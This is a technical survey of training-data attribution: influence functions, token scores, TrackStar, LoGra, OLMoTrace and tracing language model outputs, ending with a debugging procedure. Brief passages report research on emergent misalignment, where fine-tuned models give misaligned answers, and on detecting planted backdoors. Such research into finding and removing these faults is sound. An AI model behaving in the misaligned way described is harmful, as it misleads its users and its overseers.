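$$w \cdot x_q = \sum_i y_i \sum_k \beta_{ik}, \qquad \beta_{ik} = x_{ik}\,\bigl[H^{-1}x_q\bigr]_k$$

Suppose the penalty is 1 and the training set contains $(1, 0)$ with label 1 and $(0, 2)$ with label 2. The query is $(0, 1)$. The Hessian is diagonal with entries 2 and 5, so $H^{-1}x_q = (0, 0.2)$. The second feature of the second example contributes $2 \times 2 \times 0.2 = 0.8$. Everything else contributes zero, so the model predicts 0.8.

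The same formula can find a cause that is missing from the query. The features are again wool and a red square, and the labels are +1 for a sheep and −1 for a cow. The training set has a woolly sheep with a square, $(1, 1)$, and a woolly cow without one, $(1, 0)$. For a woolly sheep with no square, the model predicts −0.2, which means "cow".

| Training example | Contribution of wool | Contribution of the square |
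|---|---|---|
| Sheep with a square, label +1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Woolly cow, label −1 | −0.4 | 0 |

The contributions of wool cancel, so the whole prediction of −0.2 comes from the square on the training sheep. Because the square helped account for the label "sheep", the model relied less on wool. Erasing the square and retraining raises the prediction to exactly 0.

A derivative can give very different results from a division into shares. In the earlier example, raising the second feature of $(0, 2)$ slightly, with its label unchanged, changes the prediction at a rate of −0.24, and the rate for the first feature is −0.20. A map of derivatives would therefore colour both features almost equally, even though the first is already zero and setting the second to zero would change the prediction from 0.8 to 0. Gradient maps of a query have the same weakness. Many practical methods still use derivatives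 because they take little computation. In the maps they produce, a bright region on a training image shows where small changes would alter the image's influence, which may not be where the influence comes from.

### Shortcuts in text

*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* used the idea to look for shortcuts in labelled text. It studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another. These classifiers tend to predict implication when the two sentences share most of their words. Highlighting words in the query helps little here, because the shortcut is a relation between the sentences, and in the HANS test set every word of the second sentence also appears in the first.

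The researchers trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on 10,000 sentence pairs. For each query, they plotted the influence of every training pair against its word overlap and fitted a parabola. If the model uses overlap, high-overlap pairs should be concentrated among the most helpful and most harmful pairs, and the parabola should curve upwards. Its average curvature coefficient was about 0.0033 for HANS queries and 0.00065 for ordinary ones. To test the influence scores, the researchers removed the 10% of pairs with the highest scores and retrained the model. This lowered its confidence in its predictions by 11.6% on average, while removing a random 10% hardly changed it.

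This method works only if someone already suspects that the model relies on word overlap. The researchers also warn that finding a pattern in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model used that pattern.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, introduced the term "training-feature attribution" and tried to find shortcuts without guessing them first. For each query, they took the training texts at the top and bottom of the influence ranking, found the highest-scoring word in each, and listed the words that appeared most often. They tested this on film reviews, some of which included a rating such as "8/10". Replacing the rating with the opposite extreme changed 38% of a classifier's predictions, so the classifier relied on the ratings.

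Combining RelatIF with plain gradients ranked a rating among the top five words for 98% of queries, compared with 78% for integrated gradients on the query alone. But other combinations of methods ranged from 48% to 99%, and a user looking for an unknown shortcut cannot tell which will do well.

On HANS, choosing training pairs by similarity instead of influence gave the best results. The top word then appeared in both sentences of the training pair up to 81% of the time, compared with about 40% for RelatIF and 17% for random words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because HANS queries have complete word overlap, so their nearest neighbours probably have a lot of overlap too, whatever the model learned.

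Pezeshkpour and colleagues also found shortcuts that they believe nobody had reported. A classifier of offensive tweets relied on punctuation and on words such as "white". Hiding "white" changed a third of the predictions for tweets that contained it, while hiding a random token changed 1.8%. Another model answered questions about short passages, and its most influential training examples often had the same form as the query, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Changing "the same as" to "different from" should reverse every answer, but it reversed only 23%. These findings are convincing because the inputs were changed to test them, whereas the highlighted words only suggested what to change.

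In a user study, nine graduate students tried to identify words that the researchers had planted as shortcuts in film reviews. They found 47% of the words with training feature attribution, 32% with highlighted words in the query and 4% with a plain list of influential training reviews. Most of those given the list gave up early. With only nine people, the difference between 47% and 32% could easily be chance, but 4% is low enough to take seriously. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest limitation of their approach is that it needs a good set of queries. If no query exposes the shortcut, there is no suspicious prediction to trace.

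### Heat maps on training photographs

A single word usually means something, but a single pixel does not, so maps of training photographs are harder to read. Bacha and George score the training images by gradient cosine and then differentiate the score with respect to the pixels of a top-ranked image:

$$\text{map}(x_i) = \nabla_{x_i} \cos\bigl(\nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta),\ \nabla_\theta L(z_i,\hat\theta)\bigr)$$

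The raw map is noisy, so maps are averaged over about 50 copies of the training image, each with random noise added. The part of the image that is highlighted depends on the query. For a training photograph of a person with a dog, the map highlighted the dog when the query was labelled "dog" and the person when it was labelled "person".

They tested the maps on CIFAR-10 with a small network trained on 90% of the training images. For each of 50 test images, they chose the 20 most helpful images from the other 10%, which gave 1,000 pairs. They kept only the highest-scoring pixels of each chosen image and filled the rest with the dataset's average colour. They then took one extra training step on the modified image and measured the change in the test image's loss. They repeated this with randomly chosen pixels.

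| Pixels kept | Change in loss, top pixels | Change in loss, random pixels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.156 | −0.083 | −0.073 |
| 20% | −0.078 | +0.083 | −0.161 |
| 50% | −0.066 | −0.009 | −0.058 |
| 70% | −0.100 | −0.079 | −0.021 |
| 100% | −0.218 | −0.218 | 0 |

The top pixels helped more than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant up to 60% of pixels. Bacha and George describe the test as retraining, but they take only a single training step from a finished model, on images the model had never trained on. The test shows that the maps predict the immediate effect of a training step, but not whether a model trained from the start on masked images would behave differently.

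Some of the effect may also come from the masking. Keeping the top 10% of pixels lowered the loss more than keeping the top 50%, which is hard to explain if each added pixel adds useful information. Scattered random pixels are also a weak baseline. A better comparison would have been pixels chosen by an ordinary heat map of the training image, made without the query, to test whether tracing influence does more than locate the animal.

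Bacha and George also used the maps to explain two errors. In one, a network misclassified a sheep as a dog. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian, which looked rather like the sheep, and a photograph containing both a dog and a sheep. The map for that photograph highlighted the dog, which suggests that the sheep in it had not taught the network to label sheep as dogs.

In the other error, the network called a sheep a cow because the image had no red square. The query's Grad-CAM heat map could not reveal this, but the map of the most influential training image, a sheep with a red square, highlighted the square. This training image was helpful to the query, so someone who inspected only the harmful images might have missed the fault.

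A result from one planted square could be luck, so Bacha and George varied the strength of the shortcut. They put a coloured patch on between 0% and 100% of the dogs in a training set of dogs, ships and cars, and trained a new network at each of 17 levels. As the share of patched dogs rose, the networks misclassified more patched ships as dogs, and more of the brightest pixels on the maps fell inside the patch. This is better evidence than either case study because the maps changed in step with a known change in the data. However, the experiment tested only a compact patch in a fixed place, which is about the easiest kind of shortcut for a heat map to show.

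For image generators, *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) scores how well patches of training images match each region of a generated picture, then adds up the best matches to rank whole training images. It uses only the training data, not the model, so its maps can show where a similar patch exists but not that a particular model learned from it.

### Scores for single tokens

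Words are discrete, so a small change to a word has no obvious meaning. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* avoids the problem by splitting the training document's gradient. In a linear layer, the gradient is the sum of one term, $g_t$, for each token position $t$. Putting one term at a time into the influence function gives a score for each token:

$$\tau_t = \nabla_\theta L(z_q,\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1} g_t$$

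Apart from a constant factor, these token scores add up to the score for the whole document. They do not predict the effect of deleting a token. In "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", the model's internal state at "Warsaw" also reflects the words before it, so a high score there may depend heavily on "Curie".

Other methods define token scores differently. Berdoz and colleagues adjust one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then score each training token by the difference between its log-probabilities under the two copies. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) compares its token scores with those from EK-FAC and suggests that they differ mostly because the two methods define the scores differently. Two tools that highlight different words in the same document may therefore both be working correctly.

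### Evidence in a few tokens

Such scores are hard to check on real text because nobody knows which documents taught a model that Curie was born in Warsaw. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, solve this with invented facts. In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark (CATT), they fine-tune a 4-billion-parameter language model on documents about made-up functions, each of which always returns the same made-up value, so the model cannot have learned these facts anywhere else. They query the model for a function's output in wording that the documents about that function never use.

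The researchers varied the number of documents about each fact from 1 to 50. In some datasets, they also added one distractor per document. Each distractor is a single line that copies the query's wording and ends in the right answer but concerns a different function. They measured recall, defined here as the share of a fact's $N$ documents that a method places in its top $N$. The table shows the results for 50 facts. It includes BM25, a standard text-search formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query.

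| Method | 1 document per fact | 50 documents per fact | 50 documents, with distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

Token scores suggested two reasons for the poor results. The first is that the usual document score averages over all tokens, but only a few contain the evidence for a fact. Suppose a document has 240 tokens, and the ten that state the fact score 1 while the rest score 0. Its average is 0.04. A distractor of 12 tokens with a single token scoring 1 has an average of 0.08, so it ranks higher. Averaging only the ten highest scores gives 1 for the document and 0.1 for the distractor.

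The other reason is the loss. Language models train on cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Its slope with respect to $p$ is $-1/p$. The negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, has the slope $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$. Both losses depend on the parameters only through $p$, so

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

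At $p = 0.99$, the cross-entropy gradient is 1% of the log-odds gradient, while at $p = 0.1$ it is 90%. A model that has learned a fact well assigns high probability to the tokens that state it, so using cross-entropy instead of log-odds shrinks the gradients of those tokens and barely changes those of unpredictable tokens.

Yu and colleagues therefore computed the gradients from log-odds and kept only the ten highest token scores. With distractors and 50 documents per fact, the gradient dot product had a recall of 0.01 without either change. Keeping only the top token scores raised it to 0.30, using log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Averaged over all the datasets, the two changes together raised recall by amounts ranging from 35 percentage points for TrackStar to 72 for the gradient dot product. TrackStar still did poorly with distractors.

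The gains were smaller on CATT's other task, in which the model learns invented rules for sorting objects into two queues, such as sending a suitcase to one queue if it has a red strap. EK-FAC did best among the gradient methods, with its average recall rising from 0.19 to 0.55 after the changes, but BM25 scored 1.00. BM25 also ranks thousands of documents in about six seconds on an ordinary processor, while computing EK-FAC and two simpler gradient scores for 5,000 documents took 39 hours on a graphics processor. BM25 has an advantage here because the function names and object properties in the queries also appear in the right documents, and Yu and colleagues call for benchmarks without such clues. Even so, a text search is worth running before computing gradients to trace a fact.

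Recall on CATT does not measure the leave-one-out effect, which is probably close to zero for each of 50 documents that teach the same fact. Dropping the factor $1 - p$ takes the scores further from leave-one-out, because that factor is how an influence function accounts for examples the model already fits. Dropping it is arguably better for finding sources, because the tokens that state a fact presumably had large gradients early in training, when the model did not know the fact, and a gradient from the finished model does not reflect this.

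Retraining experiments support the change of loss. Yu and colleagues removed the highest-ranked documents from an existing fact benchmark, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. At the largest number of removals, using log-odds increased the drop in accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. Making both changes increased it from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction, so the evidence in these documents may be less concentrated. The number of tokens to keep is therefore hard to choose, since a user with real data has no known answers to tune it on.

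All of CATT's answers are single tokens, and its models were trained on each document between 4 and 200 times. Large language models are usually trained on most of their original training text far fewer times and may be less confident about it. If they are less confident, changing the loss would help less.

### Format, content and masked tokens

High scores can also reflect the form of a text. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, rewrote five sets of questions in seven answer formats, including true or false, multiple choice and structured data. Gradients for different tasks with the same kind of answer had a cosine similarity of about 0.4, after a correction for noise. The similarity was about zero for the same questions with different kinds of answer. A gradient method may therefore rank a training example highly because it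 and the query both end in a letter from A to D. Looking at the highest-scoring tokens could reveal this, and rewriting the query in another format would test it.

The most direct test of token scores is to retrain without the highest-scoring tokens. *TAME* (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow, flawed data starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. A Llama model gave misaligned answers 8.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 8.0% after fine-tuning with a random 40% of the training signal masked, and 0.4% when the masked 40% had the highest token scores. For a Qwen model, the corresponding rates were 4.5%, 6.4% and 0.1%. Because both masks removed the same amount, the difference must come from which tokens were masked. However, masking 40% of the signal does not show that any particular highlighted word caused the misalignment.

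## Tracing the output of language models

In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict ordinary text from billions of documents. Almost nobody can repeat pretraining just to trace an answer. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) estimates that even without retraining, ranking all the pretraining documents for a single query takes about as much computation as pretraining itself. Practical methods either search the text without using the model, or compute gradients and reduce the computation by compressing the gradients, sampling the documents, or both.

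### From an answer to a ranked list

A trace should start from what the model actually wrote. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, asked a model with 8 billion parameters which country Victoria Park is in. The expected answer was Australia, but the model answered the United Kingdom. The top training passage for that answer described the Victoria Park in London, so the answer had support in the training data. Tracing "Australia" instead would probably have missed that passage.

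The quantity to trace is usually the log-probability of the answer's tokens, given the prompt. If there is an obvious wrong answer to compare with, the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities is more specific, because whatever the answers have in common cancels out. Some behaviour, such as rudeness, has no single correct wording, so *Bergson* suggests generating several responses and having another language model score how strongly each one shows the behaviour. The weight on each response's log-probability then depends on how far its score is from the group's average.

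The next step is to choose which documents to score. Ruis and colleagues sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. A sample can easily miss rare sources. If ten documents state a fact and the sample takes one document in a thousand, the chance of including any of the ten is only about 1%. Choosing candidates by word search keeps the obvious sources but discards influential documents that share few words with the query. Chang and colleagues avoided both problems by scoring all 365 million passages in their model's training data, which required heavy compression.

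LoGra, from Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, compresses gradients without ever writing them out in full. A linear layer's gradient is a sum of products $\delta_t a_t^\top$, one for each token position $t$, where $a$ and $\delta$ have the same meaning as in K-FAC. LoGra shrinks the two factors with small matrices $P_o$ and $P_i$ before multiplying them:

$$\sum_t (P_o\delta_t)(P_i a_t)^\top$$

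For example, let $a = (1, 2)$, $\delta = (3, 1)$, $P_i = (1, 1)$ and $P_o = (1, -1)$. The shrunken factors are 3 and 2, and their product is 6. Compressing the full gradient, which has entries 3, 6, 1 and 2, also gives $3 + 6 - 1 - 2 = 6$. With 8 billion parameters and about 4,000 compressed numbers, an ordinary compression matrix would take up 128 terabytes, while LoGra's matrices take up about 1 gigabyte.

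Chang and colleagues' method, TrackStar, compresses gradients in a similar way and adds two corrections for curvature:

$$\text{score}(z_i, z_q) = \cos\bigl(G(z_i), G(z_q)\bigr), \qquad G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)}{\sqrt{V}}$$

Here $V$ is a running average of each parameter's squared gradient, which the training software already keeps. $P$ compresses the result to 65,536 numbers, and $R$ measures how much the compressed gradients vary in each direction. TrackStar estimates $R$ from a mixture of training passages and queries, because the queries share templates such as "is located in the following country" that would otherwise dominate the ranking.

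Suppose a gradient has one component for the template and one for the fact, and the query's gradient is $(10, 1)$. A passage that only copies the template, with gradient $(10, 0)$, has a cosine of 0.995 with the query, while a passage that only concerns the fact, with gradient $(0, 1)$, has a cosine of 0.10. If $R$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, the correction turns the query's gradient into $(1, 1)$, and both passages have a cosine of 0.71 with it.

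The final step is to read the top-ranked passages, some of which will be noise. For example, for the correct answer that Cadillac was formed in Detroit, TrackStar's top passage advertised a podcast about comics. Token scores and a search for near-copies can help to interpret the rest.

### Costs and software

Computing a gradient for every training document takes about as much work as one full pass of training, which Choe and colleagues say often costs more than $1 million for a large language model. Saving the compressed gradients means doing this work only once. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a billion tokens of text, LoGra had up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC and used a fifth of the GPU memory. But the saved gradients need a lot of storage, such as 87 terabytes for TrackStar's index.

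The *Bergson* library, from the research group EleutherAI, can either save the gradients or process documents one after another and keep only their scores. Keeping only the scores needs little storage and no compression, but the user has to choose the queries in advance.

Training already computes the quantities needed for these gradients and then discards them. Traceprop (Nautiyal, 2026) saves compressed gradients and curvature statistics during fine-tuning, so it needs no extra pass over the data. Nautiyal tested it on models fine-tuned only through adapters, which are small matrices added to an otherwise fixed network. At 1 billion parameters, Traceprop made training 2.6% longer, compared with 10.7% for the fastest setting of LogIX, the software that implements LoGra. At 6.9 billion parameters, the increases were 11.3% and 27.0%.

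Traceprop saves time but doesn't improve attribution scores. On a transformer small enough to retrain many times, its linear datamodeling score was 0.641, compared with 0.639 for LogIX. In tests on planted backdoors and wrong labels, gradient attribution did no better than ranking examples by the size of their gradients or by the similarity of the model's internal representations. Traceprop has to run while the model trains, so it can't be used on a model that someone else has already trained.

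*Bergson* recommends using the method closest to MAGIC that the budget allows. MAGIC differentiates through the whole training run. The paper tests the methods on fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model, by comparing their predictions with the actual results of 400 retrained models. MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.98, SOURCE 0.39, EK-FAC 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. TrackStar was the least accurate, but it scales best to large training sets.

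MAGIC is feasible for fine-tuning at a larger scale. *Bergson* fine-tuned adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model on 130 million tokens, then used MAGIC to score individual tokens. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% were removed.

### Searching the text itself

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that finds word-for-word matches between a response and the model's entire training data. It works with OLMo, a family of language models whose training data are public. For the largest model it covers, this means 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. OLMoTrace has five steps:

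1. Find every stretch of the response that appears verbatim in the training data and is not part of a longer match. Matches can't continue past the end of a sentence or line.
2. Keep the stretches that are least likely to occur by chance, judged by multiplying the frequencies of their tokens. For a response of 458 tokens, it keeps 23.
3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. Merge overlapping stretches and excerpts from the same document.
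5. Rank the documents with BM25, using the prompt and response as the query.

The search is fast because the index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the text "the sheep ate the grass", the list is "ate the grass", "grass", "sheep ate the grass", "the grass" and "the sheep ate the grass". The phrase "the sheep slept" would come right after the last entry, which shares its first two words, so one lookup finds the longest match, "the sheep". OLMoTrace takes about 4.5 seconds per response on a machine without graphics processors, although the index files are stored on 40 terabytes of fast disks.

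Liu and colleagues warn that a match is neither a cause of the output nor evidence that the output is true. Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse than another method on snippets longer than 15 tokens, because every new name breaks the match.

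The available methods answer different questions:

| Method | Question | Requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matching (OLMoTrace) | Where does this wording appear in the training data? | The full training text, indexed in advance |
| BM25 | Which documents share distinctive words with the query? | The candidate documents |
| Text embeddings | Which documents have a similar meaning? | The candidate documents and a separate embedding model |
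| Gradient methods (TrackStar, LoGra) | Which documents would make this output more likely if the finished model trained on them again? | The candidate documents, the model's parameters and a gradient for each document |

### Documents that state a fact

Chang and colleagues compared these approaches on 5,415 factual queries. They counted how often at least one of the top ten passages stated the fact. They also took one extra training step on each top passage, starting from the finished model, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. Gecko is a text-embedding model.

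| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Average rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | 0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11% |

Word search was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more effect on the model. In a smaller test on Wikipedia sentences, those that the dataset lists as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

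A document that states a fact may not be where the model learned it, because the model may have learned the fact elsewhere or guessed well. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa. The passage that TrackStar ranked highest was about a different man named Alemayehu, which suggests that the model had associated the first name with Ethiopia. When the question was about another man's native language, the top passage said he was born in Amsterdam, which makes "Dutch" a reasonable guess. Passages can also make an answer more likely just by mentioning it often.

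Sometimes the document did teach the fact, but early in training, so the finished model's gradients no longer reflect this. The extra training step has the same weakness. The test also favours TrackStar, because the extra step closely resembles what gradient scores estimate. Chang and colleagues found that TrackStar's top passages stated the fact more often for larger models and for models trained longer, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's leading models.

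The results also depend on the setting, and TrackStar's advantage over word search doesn't hold everywhere. Berdoz and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia abstracts and traced 25 sentences it had written. One training step on the ten passages ranked highest for a sentence changed its probability by an average of 78% with their own method, 57% with BM25 word search, and 9% with TrackStar, the same as with random passages. However, they counted changes in either direction and left out TrackStar's correction for query templates.

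Word search is not always the best way to find facts, either. In *Influcoder*, Kachler, Sileo and Denis (2026) searched 5,473 candidates for examples expressing a given fact. BM25, a word-search method, ranked 35% of these examples in its top 50, while LESS, a gradient method, ranked 50% of them there. Word search was also much worse at finding toxic examples, which need not share particular words. They also trained a small text encoder to imitate gradient rankings, and it did nearly as well as LESS on both tasks. The encoder was 18 to 35 times as fast as LoGra but did poorly on kinds of data it had not seen in training.

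For a factual answer, a text search is still the sensible first step. Gradients become more useful when the behaviour has no characteristic wording.

### Reasoning and procedures

In 2023, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* was the first work to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. It used EK-FAC on four models. Retraining was impossible, so it checked the scores against the PBRF, the result of making a trained model forget an example. It found that influence patterns varied considerably with model size. The paper notes that it traced pretrained models, so its results concern how a model learned to produce a response, not why the final assistant gave it.

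Ruis and colleagues used the same approach to study how models reason. They traced 40 factual and 40 mathematical queries for each of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For each query, they then looked for the answer in the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of their sample. They found it for 55% of the factual queries with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, which may explain the difference. For the mathematical queries, they found the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one.

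The top documents for mathematical questions often explained a method. For questions about the slope of a line through two points, documents that gave the procedure in code or formulas ranked in the top 100 for 16 of 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence others with different numbers. Factual questions mostly did not show this pattern.

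This supports Ruis and colleagues' view that the models had learned procedures and were not just retrieving answers. But a document could also have a similar influence on several questions because the questions were formatted alike. To check this, the researchers added control questions that looked like the mathematical ones but required no reasoning. The pattern was mostly absent for these controls.

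The missing answers are weaker evidence. For arithmetic, the researchers searched part of their sample and found individual reasoning steps for 13 of 20 questions in documents ranked below the top 500, so those documents were in the sample. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so most of the answers may not have been in the sample. The researchers also left out the fine-tuning data, although the answers came from fine-tuned models.

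### Removing a property and looking for it

Nobody knew which documents had actually taught these large models, so a surprising ranking could be either a discovery or a mistake. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore tested influence scores on properties with a known source. They proceeded in three steps:

1. Choose a property and remove every training sentence that has it, as far as a filter can find them.
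2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences, and keep only the test questions that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Rank the training sentences for each remaining question and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Four of the properties were grammatical. They were the use of reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", not "herself"), the use of words such as "anymore" that normally need a negation, quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", not "There are all cars"), and word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?"

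The researchers ranked sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than the incorrect one. They compared gradient cosine similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients, on a sample of 5 million sentences. These are the results for the largest model, which trained on 5.6 billion tokens:

| Property | Accuracy with all data | Accuracy after removal | Gradient similarity: top ten with the property | TrackStar | K-FAC |
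|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words that need a negation | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was best for all four. The amount of training data changed its precision only modestly, except for reflexive pronouns, where precision was clearly higher for models trained on less data. However, removing the sentences had little reliable effect on reflexives in those models, and with 68 million tokens it even raised accuracy by 3.6 points.

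BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, but this test was easy for it because the two versions differ only in the pronoun and the researchers had filtered the data by searching for such pronouns. BM25 matched the best gradient method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two properties.

Most real cases have no incorrect version to compare with. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked almost as well as using both sentences for quantifiers and word order, but much worse for reflexives and words that need a negation. A suitable wrong answer is therefore worth including when somebody can write one.

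For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, a top-ten sentence counted as correct only if it named both entities. TrackStar did best, with 35% correct for a model trained on a mixed public corpus and 26% for one trained on Wikipedia. K-FAC scored slightly lower. Random selection would give well under 1%. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences named only one entity, and 19% named both. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Scaling every gradient to the same length probably gives a single name in a very short text too much weight.

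The sentences naming only one entity may not all have been mistakes. To remove a fact, Sindlinger and colleagues deleted sentences that named both entities and, for less common entities, sentences that named either one. The retraining therefore can't show which of the deleted sentences the model had learned the fact from, and counting only sentences that name both entities may understate how well the scores found the source.

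The evidence that removal caused the forgetting is also weaker for facts. On Wikipedia, the filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model got right but gained 158 that the full model got wrong. On the mixed corpus, it lost 52 and gained 30. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that some gains came from removing competing answers, since a model trained without text about Warsaw is less likely to name it as the capital of another country. But two training runs on identical data would also disagree on some facts in both directions, so noise could explain many of the losses. The grammatical results are firmer. For quantifiers, for example, the filtered model lost 69 questions and gained one.

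### Indirect evidence for grammar

Many of the top sentences without the grammatical property were related to it. For "The boy hurt himself", a sentence like "The boy hurt his knee" might help by linking a pronoun to a male subject. Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without such sentences, so they couldn't confirm that these mattered. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in a concurrent study, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*

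They studied 15 grammatical patterns with five small models, each trained on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pair of a correct and an incorrect sentence, they traced the loss

$$-\ln\sigma(m), \qquad m = \ln p(\text{correct}) - \ln p(\text{incorrect})$$

This loss puts more weight on pairs where the model is unsure than on pairs where it clearly prefers the correct sentence. The gradient of $m$ has a weight of 0.5 at $m = 0$ and 0.05 at $m = 3$. The researchers set aside all sentences that contained the pattern itself, removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest (about 2.5% of the data), and retrained the model. They then repeated this with random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency.

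Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing the random ones for every pattern and every model. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. It was also larger than the loss from removing 60,000 sentences chosen by BM25, so shared words don't explain it. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so the influential sentences were mostly specific to their pattern.

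This is good evidence that influence scores can find useful sentences that a search for the pattern would miss. But some of the largest losses are hard to interpret because the models had not learned those patterns well. On one type of question, they were right only 31% of the time before anything was removed, while random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

For the five patterns that appeared in enough sentences, removing the indirect evidence also did more damage than removing 60,000 sentences that contained the pattern. But Dai and colleagues chose the indirect sentences for their high influence and the direct ones at random, so this doesn't show that indirect evidence matters more. A fairer test would compare the most influential sentences of each kind.

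### When the training data are not public

If a developer publishes a model's parameters but not its training data, anyone can compute gradients for documents they have. The resulting scores estimate how further training on each document would affect the model's answer, but they can't show that the model was already trained on it. Two articles about the same event could both get high scores even if only one was in the training set. Similarly, finding an output's exact wording in a public collection doesn't show that the developer used that collection.

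People who fine-tune such a model can trace what their own data changed. They have the examples and can save checkpoints, so they can use even MAGIC and SOURCE. *Bergson* notes that, for models such as Llama and Qwen, these two methods work only for fine-tuning because the developers release only the final parameters.

When the parameters are private as well, an outsider can only search for possible sources or study a different model. Liu and colleagues cite Google's Gemini app, which can check a response against current search results rather than the data that trained Gemini. Studying an open model with public training data can suggest what kinds of document matter, but the differences between model sizes found in 2023 make it risky to assume that a larger, private model learned the same way.

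A model's developer can run a full trace and publish the results, but outsiders may not be able to check them. Cohere has released the final version of the 35-billion-parameter model that Ruis and colleagues studied, and the researchers published their queries and some of the influential documents. But nobody outside the company can repeat the ranking of documents by influence without the rest of the pretraining data.

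## Using traces to find and repair faults

Most people trace a prediction because it is wrong and they want to fix the model. The trace gives them possible causes, such as a few photographs or a phrase in a document, which they still have to test.

### A debugging procedure

A careful search goes through seven steps:

1. Reproduce the fault on several queries and, if possible, on models trained with other random seeds. A single wrong answer may be an accident of one training run.
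2. List the possible causes and work out what else should go wrong under each.
3. Choose a trace that could tell those causes apart.
4. Look at both ends of the ranking and at some random training examples. A pattern in the top 20 means little if it is just as common in the rest of the data.
5. State a hypothesis that could turn out to be false, such as "the network calls a sheep a cow when the photograph has no red square".
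6. Change the query first, for example by pasting a square onto the photograph, because this takes only one run of the model. If the answer changes, change the training data and retrain, with a random change of the same size as a control.
7. Test the new model on fresh cases that played no part in the search, and on tasks that the repair should leave alone.

| Cause | What the failure looks like | Trace that could reveal it | First repair to try |
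|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels | Errors on inputs close to a badly labelled example | Each example's influence on itself, or the most harmful examples for a query with a trusted label | Correct the labels |
| Missing cases | Errors concentrated in one kind of input | Criticisms, or a ranking that a handful of examples dominate | Collect more cases of that kind |
| Shortcut | Right answers when a cue is present, wrong ones when it is absent or misplaced | Feature attribution on queries with the cue, or training feature attribution | Add examples in which the cue and the label come apart |
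| Harmful data | An unwanted trait in answers to unrelated questions | Influence on the trait across many responses | Remove or rewrite the examples |
| Fault outside the data | No pattern in the ranking, and targeted removal does no more than random removal | Tests of the code, the input processing and the model's earlier checkpoints | Fix the stage where the fault began |

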